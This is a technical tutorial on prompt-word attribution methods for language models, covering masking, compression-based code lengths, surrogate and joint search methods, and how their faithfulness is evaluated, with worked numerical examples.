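# Attributing Language Model Outputs to Prompt Words with Compression and Surrogate Models

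## What it means for a prompt word to influence an output

A language model is a program that continues text. A person or another program supplies a prompt, which may include instructions, documents and a question, and the model writes a response one piece at a time. Prompt attribution is the task of finding which parts of the prompt influenced a particular response, and how strongly. Developers use it to trace a false statement in a summary to the passage that led to it, or to find hostile instructions hidden in a web page the model has read.

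Two families of methods can attribute an output to prompt words without looking inside the model. Information-theoretic methods count the bits a word carries, or the bits it saves in encoding the response. Surrogate methods alter the prompt many times and fit a simple model to the resulting changes in the output; the best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Both need a precise definition of "influence", which starts with the probabilities a language model computes.

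### Tokens, probabilities and bits

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Christoph Molnar's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* (Mindful Modeler) splits the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens, with "Krusty" split into " Kr" and "usty". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5), and a sampling rule picks one. After Molnar's question, the most likely next token was "No", with a natural log-probability of −1.018, or a probability of about 36%.

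The chain rule turns these single steps into the probability of a whole response. For a prompt x and a response of three tokens r₁, r₂, r₃:

p(r₁, r₂, r₃ | x) = p(r₁ | x) · p(r₂ | x, r₁) · p(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂)

The model already computes each factor as it writes, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) points out. The product shrinks quickly with length, so people add the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors.

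The surprisal of a token, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and Molnar's "No" has about 1.47. The code length of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. For example, a model might respond to the prompt "Answer briefly. It will rain in Oslo tomorrow. What should I pack?" with "Pack an umbrella". With invented probabilities of 1/8 for "Pack", 1/2 for "an" and 1/4 for "umbrella", the surprisals are 3, 1 and 2 bits, so the code length is 6 bits. The probabilities multiply to 1/64, which gives the same 6 bits.

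These bits correspond to binary digits in an actual compressed file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes arithmetic coding, the procedure that turns a predictor into a file compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the share of the token that actually occurs, divides that share in the same way for the next token, and so on. After "Pack an umbrella" the remaining interval has width 1/64, and naming a point inside it takes about 6 binary digits, plus a bit or two of overhead for the whole text. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the text. Probable tokens barely narrow the interval and so add few bits, which is why a good predictor is a good compressor. Training a language model on log-loss minimizes this same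 code length.

Language models can compress text much better than ordinary compressors. On a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, Delétang and colleagues found that gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its original size, or 48.1% when it had to work in chunks of 2,048 bytes. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, working in chunks of the same size, reduced it to 8.9%. That figure excludes the model itself, which would make the compressed file about fourteen times larger than the original. Attribution compares two code lengths under the same model, so the model's size cancels. The result still depends on which model is used, because compression performance rests almost entirely on the quality of the model's predictions (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). A different model would give "Pack an umbrella" a different number of bits.

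### The attribution problem

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input X, a list of parts s₁ to s_d of that input, and a response Y that the model generated from X. It returns an attribution score for each part. A part has influence if removing it would substantially change the model's output, which in practice means that removing it lowers the probability of Y.

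This definition concerns what caused an output, which can differ from what supports it. Suppose a document reports that a drug failed its trial and the model's summary reports that it passed. No sentence in the document supports the summary, yet the sentence about the trial probably caused it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the search for supporting passages corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. Removal-based scores are contributive, so a high score is not evidence that the response is true.

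"The response" also needs a definition. With eight prompt tokens and six response tokens, one can compute 48 separate scores, or eight scores for the response as a whole, but a total can hide opposing effects on different parts of the response. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains a model's guess that Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, enjoys golf, hiking and cooking. The city scored +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores sum to −0.07, so a reader who saw only the total would think that the city hardly mattered.

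An attribution method may also assign some of the score to earlier parts of the response, because each generated token becomes input for the next one. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied a gradient method to 120 short factual questions and found that the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total score, slightly more than the question itself at 25%. It is a mistake to conclude from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen proposes stating in advance which text can receive a score and what stays fixed. For prompt attribution, only parts of the prompt can receive a score, and the response stays fixed.

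Holding the response fixed can hide a prompt word's influence when only part of the response is scored. If the model had written "Rain is likely, so pack an umbrella", deleting "rain" from the prompt would change the score of "umbrella" little, because "Rain" is still in the response. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticizes existing methods for missing influence that passes through earlier generated tokens. Scoring the whole response largely avoids the problem, because the effect of the deletion then appears at the token "Rain".

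### Units, removal and what to measure

Every method requires choosing how large the parts of the prompt should be. Tokens are the smallest option but often a poor one, because a tokenizer may split "spending" in two, and deleting "Palm" from "Palm Coast" leaves "Coast", which doesn't name a city in Florida. The Captum library of Miglani and colleagues therefore lets users group tokens into words, phrases or sentences and remove each group as one. Larger units need fewer calls to the model but give coarser answers. As a compromise, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) scores sentences first and then breaks only selected ones into phrases or words. Grouping also helps when two words supply the same information, because removing either one alone may not change the output.

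A word's measured influence also depends on how the word is removed. Deletion takes it out and closes the gap, masking leaves a placeholder in its position, and replacement puts another word there, chosen by hand or by a language model. Deleting "briefly" from the packing prompt compares the request for brevity with no request. Replacing "briefly" with "fully" compares it with the opposite request and will usually show a bigger effect. Swapping "Palm Coast" for "Seattle" measures the effect of naming that particular city, but can't show the effect of naming a city at all.

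Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a substitute. They keep the position and treat its token as unknown, averaging the response's probability over every token in the vocabulary, each weighted by how probable it is given the rest of the prompt. The score is then

A = log [ p(response | full prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

which is positive when the actual token made the response more probable than a typical token in its place would have. This is the most principled of the removal operators, and the sum over a whole vocabulary makes it an expensive one. Deletion is much simpler, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose it for ContextCite while noting that a placeholder would also have served.

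One can measure the effect of altering a prompt by rescoring the original response or generating a new one. Rescoring computes the probability of the original response given the altered prompt. Regeneration has the model write a new response and measures how much it differs from the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues implement both methods. They use the mean log-probability of the original tokens when log-probabilities are available, and otherwise a similarity score between the two texts, such as the cosine between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

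Rescoring and regeneration can disagree in either direction. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.95, and removing a word lowers this to 0.60. Rescoring shows a loss of 0.66 bits, but regeneration that always takes the most likely token returns "Yes" again and shows no change. If removing a word instead turns "Pack an umbrella" into "Bring an umbrella", rescoring may show a large loss for the original wording while a similarity measure shows almost none. Nguyen treats the two methods as answering different questions, which seems right because rescoring measures the effect on the exact original words, while regeneration shows what the model would have written instead.

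The scale of the score can change how prompt tokens rank. Nguyen used a gradient method to attribute the same output tokens by their probability, their log-probability and their logit (the raw number before the model converts it into a probability). The three rankings of prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. Leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time, gives the same order for the probability of a response as for its log-probability, because every removal is compared with the same original value. Surrogate methods average over many alterations, so their order can differ between the two scales.

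### What access permits

Someone who can only send prompts and read responses can regenerate the output from a changed prompt and score its similarity to the original, fit a surrogate model to such scores, or compare the texts with an ordinary compressor. When GPT-5 was current, Mindful Modeler listed it and Claude among the models that return no log-probabilities. Without log-probabilities, one can record whether the answer changed but can't detect probability shifts that leave the most likely token the same.

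With access to log-probabilities, a user can rescore the original response under a changed prompt. This allows them to compute code lengths, measure leave-one-out effects in bits, and fit surrogates to the response's probability. Some services return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Removing an important word may push the original token off that list, so the new probability needed to measure the word's effect is unavailable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which anyone running an open model on their own machine has.

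Access to a model's weights, its internal parameters, permits everything above as well as methods that examine its internal computation. When the model is closed or costly, a proxy model can stand in for it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a proxy in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* because explanations built on altered prompts need so many model calls.

The usual alternatives to removing words are two signals from inside the model, gradients and attention weights. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a token change slightly. Because it describes only tiny changes, it can be near zero for an important word if the output has levelled off around the actual input. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, call this failure saturation. Attention weights are the proportions in which each layer mixes information from earlier tokens. The model already computes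 them for every response, but a layer can draw on a token without that token changing the result, and quite different attention patterns can yield the same prediction. In the ContextCite experiments, average attention came close to the removal-based method on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later made attention useful by using the measured effects of removals to learn how much to rely on each of its components. People therefore still judge the faster signals against removal.

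### Judging a ranking

Suppose that removing four parts of the packing prompt, one at a time, lengthens the code for "Pack an umbrella" by the amounts below, and that two methods give the parts these scores.

| Part | Extra bits when removed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| briefly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Oslo | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| tomorrow | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Faithfulness is how well the scores agree with what changes the model's output. Method A ranks the parts of the prompt in the same order as their measured effects, giving a rank correlation of 1.0, while method B's rank correlation is 0.4. Plausibility is how well the scores agree with what people judge to be important. If readers mark "rain" and "Oslo" as the words that matter, method B is more plausible despite being less faithful, because its top two words are the ones readers marked and method A's top two include only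 one of them.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to evaluate it separately from plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. A plausible explanation can therefore conceal a fault in the model.

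The top-k drop measures faithfulness at the top of the ranking. It is the log-probability of the response given the full prompt, minus its log-probability with the k highest-scored parts removed. With k = 2, method A removes "rain" and "briefly". If the response's code grows from 6 to 15 bits, the drop is 9 bits, or 6.2 in natural logarithms. Method B removes "rain" and "Oslo". If the code grows from 6 to 12 bits, the drop is only 6 bits, so method A's pair is more influential. Method A's drop is larger than the 8 bits (5 + 3) from removing its two words separately, because words can interact.

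The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. One removes random groups of parts, adds up the scores of the parts that remain, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities of the response. A shorter code means a higher probability, so a good method has its largest sums beside the shortest codes:

| Parts removed | Code length (bits) | Remaining sum, A | Remaining sum, B |
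|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| briefly, tomorrow | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| rain | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| rain, briefly, Oslo | 17 | 0 | 1 |

Method A orders all four cases correctly, so its LDS is 1.0. Method B swaps the top two, which lowers its LDS only to 0.8, even though it gives "briefly" no credit.

Measures of faithfulness can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for several common ones, including comprehensiveness (how far the probability falls when the chosen words are deleted) and sufficiency (how far it falls when only the chosen words are kept). Suppose a prompt contains "pack", "rain" and "storms", and the model gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.9. Deleting "rain" leaves 0.85, because "storms" has a similar effect, and keeping only "rain" leaves 0.5. Deleting "pack"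 leaves 0.3, and keeping only "pack" leaves 0.1. "Pack" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the probability more, but "rain" is better by sufficiency, because keeping it alone lowers the probability less. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the intended use has to justify the choice of measure.

Testing attribution methods with deletions is somewhat circular. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out ranks parts of the prompt by that drop. More generally, a method both built and tested on deletions scores well if it predicts their effects, even if prompts with missing words make the model behave oddly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore adds to the definition of faithfulness a requirement that the altered inputs be of a kind that the model's training covered.

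### Planted words

A tester can check an attribution method by planting a word or phrase whose effect is easy to see, such as the sentence "End every answer with the word heron", and running the prompt with and without it. Suppose "heron" ends the response only when the sentence is present, and its probability at that position falls from 1/2 to one in two million without it. The sentence then raises the log-probability of "heron" by about 20 bits. The tester knows this before running any attribution method, so a method that ranks the sentence below "Oslo" is wrong about this response.

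Human judgments can't establish which prompt words influence a model's output. People who mark the important words in a prompt report what would sway a human reader, and the model may respond to different words. In the packing prompt, most people would choose "rain" and few would choose "briefly", which had 3 bits of influence in the example above.

Models sometimes ignore instructions, so the tester has to confirm in every response that the planted text had an effect. Leave-one-out passes the check almost automatically because it repeats the tester's own comparison. The check is harder for methods that never remove the planted sentence by itself. Planted text also tends to have a large effect, which makes it easy to find. ContextCite ranked injected hostile instructions first more than 95% of the time, but such a result doesn't show how well a method ranks the ordinary words below them.

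## Removing one word at a time from a system prompt

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before every user's message, such as "You are a nurse. Give a detailed answer." Developers usually want to know how the prompt's words affect answers in general, rather than one particular response. Leave-one-out can measure this too, and Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, built a version that needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on closed models.

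### Masking a word and scoring the answers

The model first answers M user inputs under the original system prompt, N times each. A scoring function f turns every answer into a number. An underscore then replaces one word of the system prompt, and the model answers the same inputs again. For "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python", the first masked prompt is "_ concisely and always suggest using Python". The importance of word k is the average absolute change in the score:

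w(k) = (1/NM) · Σ | f(answer under the original prompt) − f(answer with word k masked) |

where the sum runs over all N answers to all M inputs. Suppose the original prompt gives answers of 50, 60 and 70 words to a question, and masking "concisely" gives 140, 165 and 145. The differences are 90, 105 and 75 words, so the importance of "concisely" for answer length is 90 words.

Any function that turns a text into a number can serve as f. Hackmann and colleagues used three: word count, Flesch reading-ease (a standard readability formula), and topic similarity (the cosine between the embeddings of the answer and a topic's name). All three can score the same answers, so adding a score requires no more model calls. Using several scores also separates different kinds of influence. For example, the word "Python" might change the topic of the answers a lot but hardly affect their length.

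The absolute value hides the direction of a change. A word that shortens answers by 90 words and a word that lengthens them by 90 get the same importance, so a developer who wants shorter answers also has to look at the signed differences.

Removing one word at a time from a system prompt of W words takes (W + 1) · N · M model calls. For the seven-word Python prompt, that is 24 calls with three answers to one question, or 1,200 with three answers to each of 50 questions.

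### The suffix test

To check the scores, Hackmann and colleagues added suffixes to system prompts. They chose each suffix because it should change one of the three text scores. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B. For one dataset, GPT-4 wrote three personas (such as "You are a surgeon") and three user questions for each of 112 topics, and the researchers paired personas with questions on related topics. For the other, they paired the system prompt "Answer truthfully." with questions from SQuAD 2, which are written by humans and include some unanswerable ones.

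| Questions | Suffix | Score it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | Give a detailed answer | Word count |
| Written by GPT-4 | Prefer technical terms | Reading-ease |
| Written by GPT-4 | Focus on how [company] could help | Similarity to the company's name |
| SQuAD 2 | Respond in the form of a long story | Word count |
| SQuAD 2 | Explain the answer like I am five | Reading-ease |
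| SQuAD 2 | Describe if there are any relationships to AI research | Similarity to "AI" |

For each prompt, Hackmann and colleagues compared the impact of the whole suffix with the highest importance of any single word in it. The two correlated positively for every combination of dataset, model, suffix and score. They had too few results for Llama2-13B to claim that the method works as well on that model as on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

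The correlation is limited evidence for the ranking. It shows that suffixes with a large impact tend to contain a high-scoring word, but not that words in the suffix outrank the rest of the prompt. "Surgeon" could have ranked first every time without lowering the correlation. The planted-word check in the previous section would test whether the suffix words rank higher.

The experiments also used only one user input per system prompt, with three answers each, although the formula allows for many inputs. The word "surgeon" might matter for a question about operations but not for one about plastic waste. Hackmann and colleagues acknowledge that a word's importance depends on the user's question and varies between runs. A developer who wants a ranking that holds for a whole application therefore needs a sample of real user questions, which multiplies the number of model calls.

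The highest word score was usually larger than the impact of the whole suffix. Hackmann and colleagues expected this because one word in a suffix may raise a score while another lowers it, leaving little net effect. The exception was the suffix "Respond in the form of a long story", added to SQuAD 2 questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It usually lengthened the answers by more than the highest word score.

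They explain this by saying that "long" and "story" each lengthen the answer, and that the effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo requires the full suffix. Only the first claim fits the result. If the effect required every word, masking any one of them would remove it entirely, and that word's score would equal the suffix's impact. The scores are too low because when one word is masked, the other still produces part of the effect. Suppose answers average 80 words without the suffix, 300 with it, 240 with "long" masked and 200 with "story" masked. The suffix adds 220 words, but "long" scores only 60 and "story" only 100.

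### Fewer calls for long prompts

System prompts can be thousands of words long, so masking each word separately takes a lot of computation. Hackmann and colleagues suggest masking whole sections first, then paragraphs, sentences and words within the sections that matter. *PIZZA* (Rumbelow, 2024) presents an open-source library from Leap Laboratories that implements a procedure of this kind, called hierarchical perturbation.

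PIZZA can delete a token, mask it or replace it with a nearby token, then measure the change in either the response's probability or its meaning. In one example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. GPT-3.5 got it wrong. The attribution scores were 0.31 for "word", 0.27 for "1" and 0.09 for each piece of "pencils". Changing the request for a one-word answer led to a better response. The scores are useful for finding prompt changes to try, but a single example can't establish how often they would help identify the right one.

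Hierarchical perturbation works like a binary search that can follow several branches:

1. Split the prompt into a few large, overlapping chunks.
2. Alter each chunk as a whole and measure the change in the output.
3. Discard the chunks that score below a threshold. PIZZA sets it by default at the mid-range, halfway between the lowest and highest scores.
4. Split the remaining chunks into smaller ones and repeat, down to single tokens if necessary.

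The saving depends on how many words matter. Suppose, for simplicity, that a 1,024-word prompt is repeatedly split into halves that don't overlap. If only one word matters, the search tests 20 altered prompts, two at each of ten levels, while word-by-word removal tests 1,024. If two words in different halves matter, the search tests 38. If every word matters, the search can't discard any chunks and tests 2,046 altered prompts, about twice as many as word-by-word removal. Overlapping chunks raise this number further, and PIZZA's developers put the worst case at four or more calls per token. Word-by-word removal takes about 0.75 calls per token, because an English word is often more than one token.

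AttriBoT, a method that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel published in 2025, also reduces the computation needed by searching hierarchically, reusing stored computation between altered prompts, and using a proxy model in place of the main one. The Python package larpie offers a simplified form of the hierarchical search.

The search can lose important words when it discards a chunk. If one chunk contains both "concisely" and "thorough", removing it may leave the length of the answers unchanged, so the search discards the chunk without testing either word separately. A very strong instruction elsewhere can also cause the search to discard chunks that matter. If a planted sentence scores 20 bits and the weakest chunk scores 0, the mid-range cutoff is 10 bits, and a chunk with 5 bits of influence is discarded. The method is therefore better at finding the few strongest words than at ranking the rest.

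### Separating a word's effect from chance

A model that samples its answers gives different answers to the same prompt. If someone runs a prompt once, changes a word and runs it again, they can't tell how much of the difference between the two answers comes from the changed word. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) criticizes this common procedure for its high variance.

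Averaging over several answers, as Hackmann and colleagues do, helps only partly. Suppose that masking a word has no effect and that answer lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 words. Two independent answers then differ by about 23 words on average, so the word gets an importance of about 23. More samples make this figure more stable but don't bring it closer to zero, because the formula takes absolute values before averaging. The highest score among the words of a suffix will tend to be higher still, which may partly explain why that score usually exceeded the impact of the whole suffix.

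Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, introduced, compares two whole sets of answers and asks whether they differ by more than chance would produce. It needs only the ability to sample answers and to compute embeddings. For each word, the procedure is:

1. Sample a set of answers to the original prompt. The code in the paper's appendix draws 40 by default.
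2. Replace the word with a close synonym and sample a set of answers to the altered prompt. Rauba and colleagues had GPT-4 supply the synonyms.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, so that two answers with the same meaning in different words count as similar.
4. Compute the energy distance between the two sets.
5. Run a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would give a distance that large.
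6. Repeat for the other synonyms and for every place where the word occurs, and average the distances and the p-values.

The energy distance is

E = 2A − B − C

where A is the average distance between an answer from one set and an answer from the other, B is the average distance between answers within the original set, and C is the same average within the altered set. B and C measure how much answers vary anyway. If both are 0.20 and A is 0.30, then E is 0.20. If the synonym made no difference, A would also be about 0.20 and E would be close to 0.

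E is rarely exactly 0, so the permutation test checks whether chance could explain the measured value. It pools the 80 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 40 and recomputes E, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these splits in which E is at least as large as the measured value. If 5 of the 500 splits reach that value, the p-value is 0.01, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

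Averaging the p-values over synonyms, as DBSA does, can hide a real effect. If four synonyms give 0.002, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is about 0.45, although the first synonym almost certainly changed the answers. Reporting each substitution separately is safer, with a correction for the number of tests because about five in every 100 substitutions with no effect will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

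DBSA also requires far more sampled answers than masking. For a 100-word prompt, with three synonyms per word and 40 answers per set, DBSA requires about 12,000 answers. Masking with Hackmann and colleagues' settings would require 303 for the same prompt and a single user question.

Replacing a word with a synonym measures something different from removing it. In the packing prompt from the previous section, replacing "rain" with "showers" probably wouldn't change the advice, so DBSA would give "rain" a low score even though removing it added 5 bits to the code length. A high DBSA score means the model is sensitive to the exact wording, which is useful for finding fragile prompts. Rauba and colleagues note that their framework accepts any kind of perturbation, so one can run the same statistical test on masked or deleted words.

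Rauba and colleagues give little evidence that DBSA ranks words correctly. In their legal contract example, "agreement" and "California" scored high and "governed" scored low, which they take as confirmation that the model attends to the right terms. This shows only that the ranking is plausible, because nobody had established which words mattered to the model. On a clinical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. They interpret this as a sign that the model is stable, but a test with too few samples would give the same result.

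Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at 0.14. They conclude that different models depend on different words. That may be true, but if most words in a prompt have no detectable effect, their order is mostly chance, and two runs of the same model might disagree nearly as much. The paper shows that the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stabilizes as the number of samples grows. Comparing each model's ranking with a second ranking from the same model would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the models.

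### Words that hide each other's effect

More samples can't correct a score that is wrong because two words carry the same information. In the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", the words "doctor" and "patient" largely determine the story. But both get low scores, because the model can infer either one from the other when it is removed. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *JoPA*, report that removing one word at a time ranks "his" highest.

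Some invented code lengths show how this happens:

| Words removed | Code length of the story (bits) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | |
| doctor | 402 | 2 |
| patient | 403 | 3 |
| his | 404 | 4 |
| his, patient | 408 | 8 |
| doctor, patient | 430 | 30 |

Leave-one-out measures only single removals, so it ranks "his" first. Removing "doctor" and "patient" together has an effect of 30 bits, six times the sum of their separate effects. A linear surrogate fitted to random removals of many words at once can attribute some of this effect to each word, because some of its samples lack both.

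JoPA (Joint Prompt Attribution) looks for a set of words instead of scoring each one. Given a set size k, it seeks the k tokens whose joint masking most reduces the probability of the original response:

maximize p(response | full prompt) − p(response | prompt with k tokens masked)

Trying every set is impractical. A prompt of 100 tokens has 161,700 possible sets of three, and each would need its own call. JoPA therefore searches as follows:

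1. Compute the gradient of the objective once, with nothing masked, to get a rough estimate of each token's importance.
2. Start with the k tokens that have the largest gradients.
3. Pick one token inside the set and one outside it at random, favouring tokens with large gradients, and swap them.
4. Keep the swap if it makes the original response less probable. Otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.

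In the table above, a search for two words might start with "his" and "patient", at 408 bits. Swapping "his" for "doctor" raises the code length to 430 bits, so the search keeps the swap. The gradient step requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models. Someone with only log-probabilities could start from a random set and swap at random, but the search works less well. In *XPROMPT*, an earlier version of the work that used that name for the method, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that removing the gradient from either the starting set or the choice of swaps led to weaker sets.

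The 2024 experiments used Llama 2 7B-Chat and Vicuna 7B, with about 110 prompts from each of three datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), news items to summarize (tldr_news) and mental health counselling questions (MHC). Each method chose three tokens to mask. The table gives the probability of the original response after masking as a fraction of its probability before, so lower is better. The one-at-a-time scores come from Captum, the attribution library from the previous section.

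| Model and dataset | Random tokens | One at a time | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| Llama 2, tldr_news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| Llama 2, MHC | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Vicuna, Alpaca | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna, tldr_news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna, MHC | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

The joint search did better in all six cases, but the gap was wide only on news items with Llama 2. In the other five cases, it was between 0.03 and 0.07. The measure is also biased toward the joint search, which chooses its tokens by testing the same quantity that the table reports.

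Regenerating the response and comparing its meaning with the original's is a fairer test, because the search doesn't optimize for this similarity. With Llama 2, the joint search still changed the response more than one-at-a-time removal did. On the counselling questions, similarity fell to 0.602 with the joint search, compared with 0.663 for one-at-a-time removal and 0.787 for random tokens. With Vicuna, the advantage was at most 0.010 on every dataset. Chang and colleagues suggest that Vicuna is worse at inferring a missing word from the words around it, so redundant words compensate less for each other's removal. They didn't test this explanation separately.

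They also report that the joint search was much faster than Captum, taking about 15 seconds per prompt on Llama 2 compared with 1,170 to 1,807 seconds. Much of that gap appears to come from how they ran Captum, which rebuilt the response token by token for every altered prompt. A language model can score all the tokens of a fixed response in one pass, so leave-one-out on a 100-token prompt needs only about 100 passes, plus one for the original. The joint search does have an advantage on long prompts, because the number of swaps it makes doesn't grow with prompt length.

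JoPA returns an unranked set of important tokens, and the user has to choose the set's size, k, in advance. With k = 3, JoPA would return a third token for the "doctor" and "patient" prompt whether or not that token mattered. On Llama 2, the probability of the original response fell steeply up to two masked tokens and more slowly up to five, so trying several sizes can show where additional tokens stop making much difference. Masking several words also damages the sentence more than masking one, and some of the measured effect may come from that damage.

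Starting with leave-one-out still takes less compute. If a word that should matter gets a low score, masking it together with its most closely related words will often show whether those words were hiding its effect.

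## Counting the bits a word saves in encoding the response

Masking a word leaves a gap in the sentence, and the gap may affect the model's output as well as the loss of the word. The probabilistic attribution score of Shilpika and colleagues avoids the gap by averaging over every token that could take the word's place. The score is how many fewer bits it takes to encode the response when the original token is known.

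### The score as a saving in code length

The score is the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities of the response, one given the full prompt and one with a token unknown. In base 2, that logarithm is a difference between two code lengths. For the token at position i,

A(i) = code length with token i unknown − code length with the full prompt

In the packing example, "Pack an umbrella" took 6 bits with the full prompt. If a sender would need 10 bits when the receiver has the same model and the whole prompt except "rain", then "rain" saves 4 bits. A negative score means the token adds bits, because typical tokens in its place would have made the response more probable. Dividing a score in natural logarithms by 0.693 converts it to bits.

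Averaging out an unknown input is an older idea. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied it to image patches, building on a method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008). Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied it to text classifiers. Both papers score inputs by the change in log odds, log₂[p/(1 − p)]. This ranks the inputs in the same order as the change in log-probability, but it isn't a code length. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) also describes a version that measures the change in the information needed to establish the predicted class, which is the same saving in bits. Shilpika and colleagues extend the idea to free text and take every probability from the model they are explaining.

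### Averaging over every token that could stand there

Take the prompt "Alice moved to France. The capital of that country is" and the response "Paris". To find the probability of "Paris" when "France" is unknown:

1. Put each token v in the vocabulary at the position of "France" and compute the probability of "Paris".
2. Give each v a weight w(v), which is its probability given the words before and after the position.
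3. Multiply each probability by its weight and add up the results.

p(response | token i unknown) = Σ w(v) · p(response | prompt with v at position i)

The sum includes "France" itself. Tokens that make no sense there get weights close to zero, so they hardly affect the average.

The weights take more work, because a language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. After "Alice moved to", it computes a probability for "France" that takes no account of the rest of the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the missing part:

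w(v) = p(v | before) · p(after | before, v) / Σ p(u | before) · p(after | before, u)

Here "before" and "after" are the prompt's words on either side of the position, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Every factor on the right-hand side is a left-to-right probability, which the model can compute. A token gets a large weight if it is likely after the preceding words and also makes the following words likely.

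Suppose the prompt is "Alice moved to France to improve her French. The capital of that country is", and only country names can replace "France". After "Alice moved to", the model gives "France" a probability of 0.2 and all other countries together 0.8. The rest of the prompt has a probability of 0.098 after "France" and 0.0005 after any other country (these numbers are invented). The weight of "France" is therefore (0.2 × 0.098) / (0.2 × 0.098 + 0.8 × 0.0005) = 0.0196 / 0.02 = 0.98. In the shorter prompt, without "to improve her French", the rest is about equally likely after any country, so the weight of "France" stays at 0.2.

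### Why a predictable word scores near zero

Suppose that in both prompts the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 when the country is France and 0.01 when it is any other country.

| Prompt | Weight of "France" | Probability of "Paris" with the country unknown | Score of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice moved to France. | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188 | 2.26 bits |
| Alice moved to France to improve her French. | 0.98 | 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.882 | 0.03 bits |

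A word that the context makes predictable scores near zero even when the response depends on it. The response depends equally on the country in both prompts, since replacing "France" with "Spain" in either one would add log₂(0.9/0.01), or 6.5 bits, to the encoded response. But in the longer prompt the other words already indicate the country, so knowing it saves almost no bits.

Bayes' rule also shows how high a score can go. The same score equals

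A(i) = log₂ [ p(token i | rest of prompt, response) / p(token i | rest of prompt) ]

which measures how much the response helps someone guess the token. The numerator can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed the token's surprisal given the rest of the prompt. That ceiling is 2.32 bits for a token with weight 0.2 and 0.03 bits for one with weight 0.98. "France" comes close to its ceiling in both prompts, and no response, however dependent on the word, could have raised its score in the longer prompt above 0.03 bits. Negative scores have no such limit.

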